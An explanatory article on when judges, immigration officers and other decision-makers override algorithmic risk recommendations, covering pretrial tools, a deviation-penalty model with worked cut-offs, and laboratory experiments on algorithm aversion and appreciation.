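# Overriding an algorithm: exercising judgment or going against the data

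## What it means to override a recommendation

Courts, hospitals, lenders and immigration agencies use algorithms to estimate how likely an outcome is, such as a defendant missing a court date or a borrower defaulting. In most of these places, a person still makes the final decision and may reject the algorithm's recommendation. An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation, made by a person with the authority to do so. Following the recommendation is called adherence. Researchers have long argued over whether overrides make decisions better or worse. A narrower question is whether people override more or less often depending on what the act is called and whose name goes on it.

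In Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, magistrates decide whether to release an arrested person on a personal bond or require cash first. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the form from one such hearing. The defendant had missed court. He told the magistrate that he had been in custody elsewhere at the time, and that he knew his next court date and would attend. The magistrate granted the personal bond. The county's court data contained nothing about the custody.

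No algorithm advised this magistrate, but suppose one had counted the missed court date against the defendant and recommended detention. The same act, on the same facts, could then be described in two ways. One could write that the magistrate exercised judgment, having learned why the man missed court and given that reason its proper weight, or that the magistrate went against the data.

Institutions describe overrides both as exercising judgment and as going against the data. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) recounts how Indiana's supreme court, and later Wisconsin's in *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, accepted risk scores in criminal sentencing on the understanding that judges keep discretion over how much weight to give them. On that view, departing from a score is part of the job. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has a tool that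 recommends whether to detain a person, and officers can accept or override the recommendation, according to court papers in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*. Over two fiscal years, officers released 11,754 people whom the tool had recommended detaining, 3% of all such recommendations, and an audit by the inspector general found too little justification in 190 of 266 sampled override files, as reported in HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*.

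### Data, prediction, recommendation

The phrase "going against the data" conflates data, predictions and recommendations. Data are recorded facts. A prediction is an algorithm's estimate of how likely an outcome is, such as a risk score. A recommendation is an action proposed by applying a rule or cut-off to a prediction.

In the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used American pretrial tool, the steps are visible. The tool turns nine factors into scores for three outcomes, which *How the PSA Works*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the initiative that supports the tool, lists as failure to appear, new arrest and new violent arrest. The scores alone are not recommendations. In New Orleans, staff look up two of them in a grid that gives one of five risk levels, and a flag for violence raises the level by one. Under the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety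 Assessment Model*, Levels 1 to 4 lead to release with increasing supervision, and Level 5 leads to a detention hearing. Local officials chose the cutoff between Levels 4 and 5, which the nine factors do not determine.

*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes in full the risk tool Kentucky used from 2011 to 2013. The tool scored defendants from 0 to 24 based on twelve questions. Scores of 6 to 13 counted as moderate risk and 14 or more as high. From June 2011, state law recommended no money bail for low and moderate risk and made no recommendation for high risk, so the difference between 13 and 14 points determined whether there was a recommendation to override. Judges saw only the risk category, not the score.

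A hypothetical defendant has a pending case (7 points), an earlier failure to appear (2), misdemeanor convictions (2), a history of drug abuse (2) and no verified means of support (1). His total is 14, which is high risk. If he missed the earlier date because he was in jail in the next county, a judge might reasonably disregard those 2 points. That lowers his total to 12, for which the state recommends release without money bail. A judge who releases him on this basis has corrected one item of data and left the other four unchanged.

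Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calls a recommendation a normative mapping from predictions to actions, and notes that the same predictions can support many different recommendations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk tools in criminal justice, make the same point about the cut-off for "high" risk. Data alone can't determine whether that should be a 20% or a 45% chance of reoffending, because the answer depends on how one weighs wrongly detaining someone against releasing someone who reoffends.

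Until 2017, the immigration tool could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. The agency then removed the release option, and Hausman (2025) found in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* that actual releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Albright notes that the agency altered the tool's predictions at the same time, so the fall doesn't isolate the effect of removing the release recommendation. Still, an officer who released someone after the change was departing from a policy under which the tool never recommended release, however low the person's risk.

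Sources differ on whether to use the word "recommendation" at all. New Orleans heads its table "Release & Supervision Recommendations", but APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* tells courts not to view the grid as providing recommendations. It prefers to call the conditions "presumptive", meaning a starting point, because judges often have additional information about the person or the case. The guide also advises limiting exceptions, since too many would overshadow the rule, so it is consistent with describing an override either as exercising judgment or as going against the data.

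Strictly speaking, a person can override a recommendation only if it is explicit and they are free to refuse it. A judge who receives only a score has no explicit recommendation to override, though the judge may well read a high score as advice to detain. An override is also impossible when a rule settles the outcome by itself, because nobody has the authority to depart from it.

### Private information and the broken leg

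Private information means facts about a case that the person has and the algorithm lacks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi model the algorithm's prediction as a function of recorded characteristics, *f(X)*, and the judge's prediction as *g(X, U, ε)*. Here *U* stands for relevant facts that nobody recorded, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo, and *ε* stands for noise, such as the judge's fatigue or a defendant's demeanour that is a poor guide to risk. Someone who calls an override "judgment" is in effect assuming that *U* led to it, while "going against the data" suggests that *ε* did. The judge may be unable to tell which it was, because a misleading impression can feel just like insight.

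The classic example comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared expert judgment with actuarial tables. Recht (2025) retells it in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. A table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should put his chance of going near zero, despite the table.

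The broken leg is a good reason to override the table because the table has no entry for it, anyone can check it, and it moves the probability past any cut-off a sensible person would choose. Many courtroom facts lack at least one of these features. The Harris County defendant's custody was missing from the data and bore directly on why he had missed court, but the form records only his word that he had been in custody. Confirming this with a phone call to the other jail would have made it a stronger reason to override.

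Meehl wrote that when a clinician insists a case is different, we should count how often the clinician is right on such occasions, and ignore the clinician if the formula still does better. He had reason to doubt clinicians, and the evidence has grown since. Recht reports a later meta-analysis of 136 predictions in which mechanical methods did substantially better in 46%, the two did about equally well in 48%, and clinicians did substantially better in under 6%. Meehl's question assumed, however, that clinician and formula worked from the same data. These results are therefore strong evidence against experts who reweigh facts the formula already includes, but much weaker evidence against an expert who has found a new fact.

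Manchanda and colleagues fitted families of small decision trees to about 22,000 Harris County bail decisions and looked for rulings that no good tree could reproduce, which made up about 18% of cases. They then read the files on 100 of them. Every one was explained by a form error, by charges outside the county that the data did not cover, or by case details that the magistrate knew but the dataset lacked, such as how brutal an assault had been. This is decent evidence that a ruling can look arbitrary in the data and still have a stated reason behind it. It does not show that the reasons were good, and the form errors were not exercises of judgment.

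Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of that 90% did no better than chance. The working-paper version adds that the other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Private information can justify an override, but most of these judges did not use it to make better decisions.

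### Why the wording should make no difference

Consider a judge who cares only about avoiding mistakes, weighted by how bad they are. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, write down what such a judge should do. Let *p* be the probability, given everything the judge knows, that the defendant will fail to appear or commit a new crime if released. Let *c*₁ be the cost of jailing someone who would have caused no trouble, and *c*₂ the cost of releasing someone who does. Release has an expected cost of *p* × *c*₂, and jail has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*₁. The judge should release whenever

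*p* ≤ *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂).

If a bad release is three times as harmful as a needless detention, the judge should detain only when the risk is above 25%. Suppose the algorithm puts the risk at 40%. If the custody story, properly weighed, lowers that to 15%, the judge should release. If it lowers the risk only to 30%, the judge should detain, however compelling the story seemed. The cut-off doesn't depend on what the decision is called or who signs it.

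The wording used to describe an override can change what a judge believes about the algorithm, which matters when interpreting experiments. A judge who hears that release would "go against the data" may infer that the algorithm has already allowed for excused absences, and it is then rational to give the excuse less weight. The phrase would then have changed *p*. An experimenter who wants to measure the effect of description alone has to make sure that both groups believe the same things about what went into the algorithm and how accurate it is.

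People may also care about more than accuracy. McLaughlin and Spiess build their model around what could be called a deviation penalty, the extra loss a person expects from making an error against a recommendation, compared with making the same error when there was no recommendation.

Psychologists have two older terms for reliance that depends on more than accuracy. Algorithm aversion means relying on an algorithm less than on a person or oneself when its accuracy warrants more reliance. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named it in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), following experiments in which people chose inferior human forecasts over an algorithm's. Algorithm appreciation, named in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), means giving advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm than from a person. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that people show both, depending on the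 context. Neither term covers what people call the act of departing from a recommendation.

### Description, attribution, feeling and behaviour

People tend to confuse the description of an override with its attribution, the feelings involved and the behaviour itself. Description is the wording, such as "judgment", "discretion", "deviation" or "against the data". Attribution is assigning the decision and its outcome to a particular person, system or institution. The person's feelings might include pride, unease or dread of a newspaper story. Behaviour is whether the person departs from the recommendation.

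Any of these can change without the others changing. A court could start publishing each magistrate's name beside their releases, which would alter attribution, while still calling the releases "discretionary". A magistrate could feel sick about a release and order it anyway. Albright explains her Kentucky results through attribution. Once the state recommends leniency, some of the blame for a lenient decision that goes wrong falls on whoever designed the recommendation, even if the decision is described the same way as before.

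Studies often change several factors at once. When participants choose between their own forecast and a model's, their choice determines both the source of the forecast and who is responsible for any mistake. Requiring officers to justify each departure in writing treats the departure as an anomaly and also brings it to a supervisor's attention. Hausman found that after 2017, supervisors at the immigration agency became more likely to overrule officers who departed from the tool to order a release. An officer who stopped departing from it might have felt disloyal to the data, or might have expected to be overruled.

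### What each description predicts

If overriding a recommendation feels like going against the data, people are likely to do it too rarely, following the recommendation even when they know a fact that lowers the risk below the cut-off. They are also likely to fear blame, especially when an error is easy to trace to them. They would probably try to protect themselves, perhaps by finding a colleague who agrees or writing a long note in the file.

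If overriding an algorithm feels like exercising judgment, people will probably do it freely and may take pride in it. A magistrate who sees discretion as the skilled part of the work has a reason to use it, sometimes on evidence no better than a defendant's manner. The likely mistake is then to override on too little evidence, which Angelova and colleagues seem to have found often.

A raw override rate is not enough to decide between these accounts. ICE officers released 3% of the people their tool recommended detaining. In the first randomised field trial of the PSA, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges departed from the recommendation about 30% of the time. These figures don't establish that the officers were afraid or that the judges were confident in their professional judgment, because the two groups faced different laws, tools and people. An officer with no private information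 also has no good reason to depart from the recommendation. A better test would present the same case, with the same facts, under two descriptions.

### The kinds of evidence

Very few studies make that comparison, and most of the evidence is indirect. Researchers can use a formal model to calculate how many good overrides a given fear of blame would suppress, but they have to assume how strong that fear is. Laboratory experiments make it easiest to change a phrase or a name while holding everything else constant. But participants in many of them see only the recorded facts that the algorithm also uses, so they have little private information. Studies of mock jurors and the public measure how much blame observers assign to someone who overrode an algorithm, but not whether decision-makers foresee that blame and act on it.

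Court records capture actual departures from recommendations and their consequences. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a trial in which researchers gave a judge risk scores and a separate recommendation together in randomly selected cases, so the comparison measures their combined effect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain two further difficulties with such records. Nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released (the selective labels problem). A judge may also be weighing retribution or deterrence as well as risk (the omitted payoff problem), so a departure need not mean the judge disagrees with the prediction. Company records can link managers' overrides to sales or costs, where the outcome is often easier to see, but they don't show what the manager felt. Interviews with professionals can provide the feelings and reasons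 they are willing to share, but not a reliable count of how often they depart from recommendations.

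## A model in which going against a recommendation has its own cost

A judge who cares only about mistakes applies the same cut-off whatever the algorithm recommends. McLaughlin and Spiess model a judge who is hurt more by a mistake when the algorithm had advised against it. They call such preferences recommendation-dependent, meaning that a recommendation changes what the judge wants to avoid as well as what the judge believes. Their model has no term for the wording of an override or the name attached to it. But either could plausibly make a failed override hurt more or less, and the model can show which decisions would then change.

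### The setting

A designer, such as a court system, chooses a rule that turns recorded facts into one of two recommendations, "safe" or "risky". A decision-maker sees the recommendation, adds any private information, and takes the safe or the risky action. In a bail case, detention is safe and release is risky. The outcome is bad if the defendant would miss court or commit a new crime once released, and good otherwise. The recommendation may reflect information that the judge lacks, such as patterns across thousands of past defendants.

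Designer and judge agree on how bad the two mistakes are. As before, *c*₁ is the cost of a needless detention and *c*₂ the cost of a bad release. The judge also faces two deviation penalties that the designer does not count:

- Δ₂ comes on top of *c*₂ when the judge releases someone against a "safe" recommendation and the person causes trouble.
- Δ₁ comes on top of *c*₁ when the judge detains someone against a "risky" recommendation and the person would have caused none.

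The paper writes these costs as c_I, c_II, Δ_I and Δ_II, after Type I and Type II errors. Both penalties are extra costs that apply only when an override turns out to be a mistake.

### Deriving the cut-offs

Again let *p* be the judge's probability of a bad outcome, which now includes whatever the recommendation reveals about the case. Without penalties, the judge releases up to the familiar cut-off:

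*p*\* = *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂).

After a "safe" recommendation, detention still has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*₁, but the expected cost of release rises from *p* × *c*₂ to *p* × (*c*₂ + Δ₂). The judge should now release only up to

*p*(safe) = *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + Δ₂),

which is lower than *p*\*. After a "risky" recommendation, release carries no penalty, and the expected cost of detention rises to (1 − *p*) × (*c*₁ + Δ₁). The cut-off becomes

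*p*(risky) = (*c*₁ + Δ₁) / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + Δ₁),

which is higher than *p*\*. The penalties therefore make the judge stricter when the algorithm recommends detention and more lenient when it recommends release.

Take the earlier example, with *c*₁ = 1 and *c*₂ = 3, and set both penalties to 1. The cut-off of 0.25 falls to 1/5, or 0.20, after "safe", and rises to 2/5, or 0.40, after "risky". Here is what the judge does with two defendants:

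| Judge's final belief | No penalties | After "safe" | After "risky" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | release | **detain** | release |
| 0.30 | detain | detain | **release** |

At a belief of 0.22, the expected cost is 0.66 for releasing the defendant and 0.78 for detaining them, so release is the better decision. But the penalty raises the judge's personal cost of release to 0.88, so the judge detains the defendant. At a belief of 0.30, detention is better, with an expected cost of 0.70 compared with 0.90 for release. But after a "risky" recommendation, the judge's personal cost of detention doubles to 1.40, so the judge releases the defendant.

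These beliefs already include the recommendation's information. A judge might have put the risk at 0.12 after the hearing and raised it to 0.22 on learning that the algorithm recommended detention. There is nothing wrong with learning from the recommendation in this way. But the penalty for going against it can then lead a judge who still thinks release is the better choice to detain anyway. Researchers who see only the final decision can't easily separate the effect of learning from the effect of the penalty.

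The same penalty of 1 moved the cut-off by 0.15 when added to the cost of a needless detention, and by 0.05 in the other direction when added to the cost of a bad release. It doubled the first cost but raised the second by only a third. A penalty's size relative to the cost of the mistake therefore matters more than its absolute size.

### When the judge is certain

These penalties don't deter a judge who is certain. If *p* is zero, release can't turn out to be a mistake, so the judge releases however large Δ₂ is. Meehl's broken-leg example is close to such a case. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that as the penalties grow without limit, the chance of the judge making a mistake against the algorithm's advice shrinks to zero. In that limit, the judge overrides only when certain. The penalties do most harm in unclear cases, where either action could easily turn out wrong and agreeing with the algorithm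 becomes the judge's main consideration.

They also consider a flat cost, *d*, which the judge incurs for every override, right or wrong. One example is a form that officers must fill in for each override. The cut-off after "safe" is then (*c*₁ − *d*) / (*c*₁ + *c*₂), or zero if *d* is larger than *c*₁. With the costs above, a flat cost of 0.2 gives a cut-off of 0.20, the same as the penalty of 1. The two differ near certainty. A judge with a flat cost above 1 would detain a defendant known to be harmless to avoid filling in the form. Cases in which the person has no doubt can therefore help distinguish fear of a failed override from dislike of the paperwork.

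### What following too often costs

McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate the model with an artificial population. For each defendant, the judge and the algorithm each have a number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and the defendant causes trouble if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The algorithm recommends detention if its number is above one half.

With no penalties, the judge overrides 12.5% of "safe" recommendations and 37.5% of "risky" ones. That gap arises entirely because the model treats one mistake as worse than the other, so a researcher who saw only the rates would be wrong to conclude that the judge was afraid to release people against advice. With both penalties at 1, the rates fall to 10% and 30%.

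The average cost per case, leaving out the judge's personal penalties, rises from 0.1875 to 0.20. A judge with no algorithm would average 0.375, so penalties of this size remove only about a fifteenth of the algorithm's benefit. If the penalties are so large that the judge always obeys the algorithm, the average rises to 0.50, which is worse than having no algorithm. McLaughlin and Spiess show more generally that a recommendation can do more harm than good when the penalties are very high and the person's private information is much better than the algorithm's. Without penalties this couldn't happen in their model, because a judge who understands a recommendation can always discount it.

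### Where the penalty might come from

McLaughlin and Spiess offer an institutional reason and a psychological one. The institutional reason is that bad outcomes attract audits, lawsuits and criticism, and investigators can cite a departure from the recommendation as evidence of fault. A doctor accused of malpractice has to show that the treatment followed accepted practice. A manager whose new employee performs badly can more easily explain the hire if the pre-employment test was favourable. Whether observers blame people more for failed overrides is an empirical question, but expecting more blame is enough to make overriding less attractive to the decision-maker.

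This kind of penalty is likely to differ between the two kinds of error. A released defendant who commits a crime may make the news, while a needless detention may never be discovered. An insurer may object to an unnecessary medical test, but a missed diagnosis can lead to a lawsuit. Δ₂ should therefore usually be larger than Δ₁.

The psychological reason comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice under risk. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and give losses extra weight, here a factor λ greater than 1. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the reference point is the outcome of following the recommendation. When the recommendation is "safe", detaining leaves the judge at the reference point, while releasing is a gamble. If the defendant behaves, the judge gains *c*₁ by avoiding a needless detention. If not, the judge loses *c*₂,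 which feels like λ × *c*₂.

This leads to the same choices as deviation penalties of

Δ₁ = (λ − 1) × *c*₁ and Δ₂ = (λ − 1) × *c*₂.

If losses weigh twice as much as gains, the penalties in the bail example are 1 and 3, and the cut-offs are about 0.14 after "safe" and 0.40 after "risky". The larger penalty applies to the mistake that was already worse, so both explanations give a reason for focusing mainly on Δ₂.

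What would make the penalty go away depends on its cause. If judges fear an audit, the penalty should shrink when nobody else can see the recommendation and grow when a court publishes names. If the cause is loss aversion, the penalty could persist even in complete privacy. Wording might also matter by changing the reference point. "Going against the data" implies that the recommended action is the starting point, while "exercising judgment" makes it easier to start from one's own assessment. This is speculative, since McLaughlin and Spiess assume the reference point and don't test what sets it. The field evidence they cite includes Albright's finding that recommendations changed how Kentucky judges weighed risks.

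Norm theory, which is not part of their model, suggests that regret could also contribute. Kahneman and Dale Miller argued in *Norm Theory* (1986) that people react more strongly to a bad outcome when it follows from an abnormal choice, because they can easily imagine the normal one. In one of their examples, two drivers each give a ride to a hitchhiker who robs them. The first driver almost never picks up hitchhikers, and the second often does. Most respondents expected the first driver to feel more regret, but expected other people to criticise the second more.

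An override is abnormal where people rarely override. Norm theory therefore suggests that an ICE officer, whose colleagues rarely release anyone against the tool's advice, would feel more regret than a judge in the PSA trial, where departures were common. This could reinforce itself, as rare overrides cause more regret and the prospect of regret makes them rarer still. Calling overrides a routine part of the job might weaken this cycle. The hitchhiker example also suggests that regret and blame are separate penalties, since the respondents assigned them to different drivers.

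### A pressure in the other direction

Deviation penalties push people towards the algorithm, but concern for their image may push some people away from it, because they fear that visibly relying on a machine looks lazy or unskilled. McLaughlin and Spiess's model doesn't include this image cost. The following extension adds one for illustration, with invented numbers. Let *k* be the cost to the judge of visibly following a recommendation, however the case turns out.

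After "safe", detaining means following. It now has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*₁ + *k*, while release still costs *p* × (*c*₂ + Δ₂). The cut-off is

(*c*₁ + *k*) / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + Δ₂).

With the same costs as before and *k* = 0.25, the cut-off is 1.25/5, or 0.25, the same as for a judge with no penalty and no image concern. The defendant at 0.22 again goes free. After a "safe" recommendation, the two judges would make the same decisions if they held the same beliefs, even though the penalty and the image concern push one of them in opposite directions. A judge can therefore have an ordinary override rate while under both pressures.

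Changing the pressures one at a time would reveal them. If the judge could follow the algorithm without anyone noticing, *k* would disappear and the cut-off would drop to 0.20. If the court instead promised not to investigate failed overrides, Δ₂ would disappear and the cut-off would rise to about 0.31. The judge would then release a defendant at 0.30, even though detention would be better. Removing a penalty can therefore make decisions worse if the penalty was offsetting an image concern.

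Comparing the two recommendations would also help. After "risky", releasing follows the algorithm, and the cut-off is (*c*₁ + Δ₁ − *k*) / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + Δ₁), or 0.35. The same *k* that cancelled the penalty after "safe" only partly offsets it here.

Publishing decision-makers' names would probably increase both pressures, because failed overrides would be easier to trace and reliance on the algorithm would be easier to see. If a court published names and the override rate stayed the same, magistrates might still care about being named.

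### Withholding some recommendations

A designer who knows that judges follow a recommendation of "safe" too readily can make that recommendation less often. McLaughlin and Spiess show that this is the right adjustment under some technical assumptions and for small penalties. They also propose withholding the recommendation when the algorithm's prediction is least certain. The judge can then act on private information without a penalty for going against a recommendation.

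If the algorithm in the artificial population recommends release for the lowest third of its numbers, detention for the highest third, and nothing for the middle third, the average cost with both penalties at 1 falls from 0.20 to about 0.13. Most of this improvement is unrelated to the penalties. For a judge who faces none, the cost falls from 0.1875 to 0.125, because three possible messages carry more information than two. Better decisions after a designer adds a "don't know" option are therefore weak evidence that people had been afraid to override.

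Going against a numerical risk score can carry a penalty too, because a judge may read a high score as advice to detain even if the algorithm recommends nothing. Hiding middling scores only removes information, which would make a judge without penalties worse off. McLaughlin and Spiess give an example in which hiding a narrow band of scores still helps a judge who faces penalties. Such an improvement would be stronger evidence of penalties, although relief from information overload could also produce it. The remedy also depends on how people interpret a missing score. If they take it as a sign that the risk is especially high, it may act as a recommendation.

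#### The hiring experiment

In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) tested withheld recommendations in an online hiring game with 1,083 participants. Participants decided whether to hire each of 25 invented applicants. They knew each applicant's role (engineering, sales or communications), while the algorithm had access only to a personality type from A to E. A chart showed participants how role and type together determined who was a good hire. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of those in sales and 40% of those in communications. The best possible decisions based on role alone, or on type alone, would be right 76% of the time. Participants could earn a $2 bonus if one randomly chosen decision was correct.

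One algorithm recommended whatever would be best if it were deciding alone. Another ignored engineering applicants, on the assumption that people would know to hire them, and gave the best advice for the rest. Each also had a version that made no recommendation for types B and C. Participants without an algorithm were right 69.5% of the time. The others did better:

| What the advice was designed for | Advice on every type | No advice on types B and C |
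|---|---|---|
| The algorithm deciding alone | 76.2% correct | 78.8% correct |
| Sales and communications applicants | 81.6% correct | 80.1% correct |

Withholding advice helped with the first design but not with the second, where the small drop is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Targeting the advice at applicants people were unsure about helped more than withholding it. An ideal reasoner would have done best with the version in the bottom right, making only one mistake in 25. Real participants did not do best with it, and McLaughlin and Spiess think the more complicated algorithm may have been harder to use.

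This result modestly supports withholding recommendations, but it is weak evidence about deviation penalties. The experiment did not vary the penalty for a failed override, and the bonus depended only on being right. The improvement in the top row could easily have come from more informative recommendations. When that algorithm advised on everyone, it recommended hiring four of the five types, so participants learned very little from "hire". Once it skipped B and C, "hire" meant D or E. Participants also often overrode the algorithm for engineering applicants, and were right to. The model would predict this at any level of penalty, because participants knew these applicants were good.

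#### The abstention experiment

The model treats each case separately, so withholding a recommendation about one defendant has no effect on how the judge responds to advice about the next. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested for such an effect in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. Their 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, each time choosing an answer, seeing the AI's response, and then keeping or changing their choice. One group received advice every time. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when its input seemed beneficial, and on two of the middle four decisions it displayed "No advice available." Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option.

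The effect depended on how expert people thought they were. Among the 115 participants who thought most highly of their own financial skill, acceptance of the final recommendations was 38.2% when the AI had always advised and 53.3% when it had sometimes abstained. Among everyone else, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, but the drop was not statistically significant in the main models. The two groups' responses to abstention differed significantly. Actual accuracy on the questions did not predict who responded well to abstention, so the effect apparently depended on people's confidence in their own expertise.

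Self-rated experts seem to have tired of constant advice. On questions they had initially got wrong, their acceptance of the AI's advice fell from 56.7% to 41.4% over the session if the AI always advised, but held up if it sometimes abstained. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the mental effort of repeatedly weighing the AI's view against one's own. The experts did report less of this burden when the AI sometimes abstained (2.1 against 2.6 on a five-point scale), but in the researchers' own analysis, the burden accounts for only about 2.3 of the 15 percentage points of raw difference in acceptance.

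When one group got no advice, the other got a recommendation to switch to a different good option, even if the participant had already chosen well, so the comparison also wasn't simply between silence and ordinary advice. Such recommendations could be irritating, although people whose choices were contradicted more often were no less likely to accept advice later.

Abstaining made confident people more willing to follow the AI afterwards, which is awkward for a designer who hopes that withholding advice will free people to use their judgment. This was harmless in the experiment because the advice was always sound, so no override would have been right. In a courtroom, a magistrate may know something the algorithm doesn't, and greater acceptance could suppress good overrides. The experiment also doesn't test McLaughlin and Spiess's remedy directly, since its AI abstained at random and they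 would have it abstain on borderline cases.

The study's participants may also have felt little deviation penalty in the first place. They committed to an answer before seeing the AI's advice, and the screen then showed that answer already filled in. Keeping it took no effort, so their reference point was probably their own choice rather than the AI's. McLaughlin and Spiess cite two studies in which people followed an algorithm more closely when they saw its recommendation at the outset than when they first made a provisional judgment. Courts might therefore weaken the penalty, without withholding any information, by asking magistrates to write down their own view before seeing the recommendation.

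## Laboratory experiments on ownership and wording

Writing down a view before seeing the recommendation may protect a magistrate's useful private information from a deviation penalty, but it could also leave the magistrate attached to a poor first guess. Psychologists use the term psychological ownership for the tendency to value a forecast more because it is one's own. This tendency makes the classic experiments on algorithm aversion harder to interpret, because most of them asked people to choose between a model's forecasts and their own. Someone who refused the model may have disliked it, or may just have had a high opinion of their own forecasts.

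### Choosing between a model and oneself

In the five experiments behind the term "algorithm aversion", Dietvorst and colleagues asked 2,367 people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory played an admissions officer and predicted how real business students had ranked in their class. They and the model had the same eight facts about each student, such as test scores and interview quality. All but a control group began with 15 practice students, for whom they saw the model's predictions, their own, or both, along with the right answers. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's forecasts or their own on ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

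People who had seen the model's predictions, and therefore its mistakes, chose it less often, even though it was more accurate than human forecasters in every experiment. Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's in predicting students, and 90–97% more in a second task, ranking American states by their number of airline passengers. Of the people who saw both human and model forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. In three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison, those who saw the model do better were still significantly less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform.

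Seeing mistakes seems to have lowered participants' confidence in the model more than their confidence in themselves. In the first experiment, confidence in the model averaged 3.0 out of 5 in the control group and 2.5 among those who had seen only the model's performance. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts averaged 2.7 in the control group and 2.5 among those who had seen only their own performance, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

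In the last experiment, 354 people chose between betting on the model and betting on a stranger from the first experiment, after seeing the same practice results as that stranger. Seeing the model's mistakes still made them less likely to bet on it, so self-regard can't explain all of the aversion. But they bet on the model more often than participants in the first experiment, who had chosen between the model and themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be stronger in people whose own forecasts the algorithm would replace, though they warn against reading too much into a comparison across experiments.

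These choices were not quite overrides, because participants picked one forecaster for all the paid predictions without seeing a recommendation for any particular case. They also had very little private information, since the model used the same facts. (The airline task was a partial exception, because anyone who knows how busy Atlanta's airport is knows something about Georgia that the number of airports there doesn't show.) In both admissions experiments that asked about it, participants still rated the human forecaster better than the model at detecting exceptions, even though the task offered almost no broken legs to find.

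### What permission to adjust changes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, went on to test whether people would accept a model if they could change its forecasts. In the first of four experiments, participants predicted how 20 real high-school students had scored on a maths test, and learned that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group had to take the model as it stood or do without it. A second could move each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles. A third could replace ten of the 20 forecasts with any figure they liked. The next two experiments varied the task and the limits, and permission to make changes had a large effect each time:

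| Experiment | Chose the model when they couldn't change it | Chose the model when they could |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores, 288 people | 32% | 76% (each forecast by up to 10 percentiles); 73% (ten forecasts by any amount) |
| Airline passengers, 1,040 people | 47% | 75% (each forecast by up to 5 ranks); 77% (ten forecasts by any amount) |
| Test scores, 816 people | 47% | 71% (up to 10 percentiles); 71% (up to 5); 68% (up to 2) |

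The bottom row is the most surprising. A limit of two percentiles attracted about as many people as a limit of ten, although moving a forecast by two percentiles does little to correct a typical miss of 17.5. The bonus changed by 10 cents for every five percentiles of average error, so even perfect use of the two percentiles could have earned a participant at most 10 cents more. On average, participants with a limit of two moved the forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles, and those with a limit of ten moved them by only 5.

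Permission to adjust the model's forecasts changes how a person can act on a doubt. A participant who suspected that the model would misjudge one unusual student could correct that forecast and still use the model, whereas without permission the only way to act on the suspicion was to reject the model for all 20 students. This fits Dietvorst and colleagues' explanation that people dislike being unable to step in when they think the algorithm is wrong.

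The fourth experiment suggests that contributing also changes how people feel about the model. The researchers assigned 818 participants to use the model unaltered, to adjust it by up to 10 percentiles, or to use it as much or as little as they liked. After ten forecasts, everyone learned how large their errors had been. Only the people who had to use the model unaltered became significantly less satisfied with their method. When participants then chose a method for ten more forecasts, 30% of those who had been able to make changes chose the model alone, compared with 12% of those who hadn't.

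Participants may have viewed the model more favourably because the forecasts were now partly their own. But the researchers didn't measure ownership, and there is another possible explanation. People in the unaltered group only looked at the model's forecasts, while the others had to produce an answer for each student and may have learned how hard the task was.

Courts can't copy this directly, because a magistrate usually has to either release or detain a defendant, so a small correction to a score matters only near a cut-off. Permission to take off 2 points would help the hypothetical Kentucky defendant, whose excused absence had pushed him into high risk. It wouldn't change the outcome for a defendant with 20 points, though it might change the judge's opinion of the tool. A tight limit also makes sense only if the person rarely knows anything important. It would stop someone who knew about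 Professor Glotz's broken leg from making the large correction that the case calls for.

### Ownership before there is anything to own

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore tested in a single experiment whether people would choose a model over their own estimate or a stranger's. They borrowed the airline task and recruited 403 people, none of whom saw the model perform first. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the model, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own.

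Confidence in the model was nearly the same whether the alternative was a stranger's estimate (3.8 out of 5 on average) or the participant's own (3.7). Confidence in the human estimate differed more, averaging 2.5 for a stranger's and 2.9 for the participant's own.

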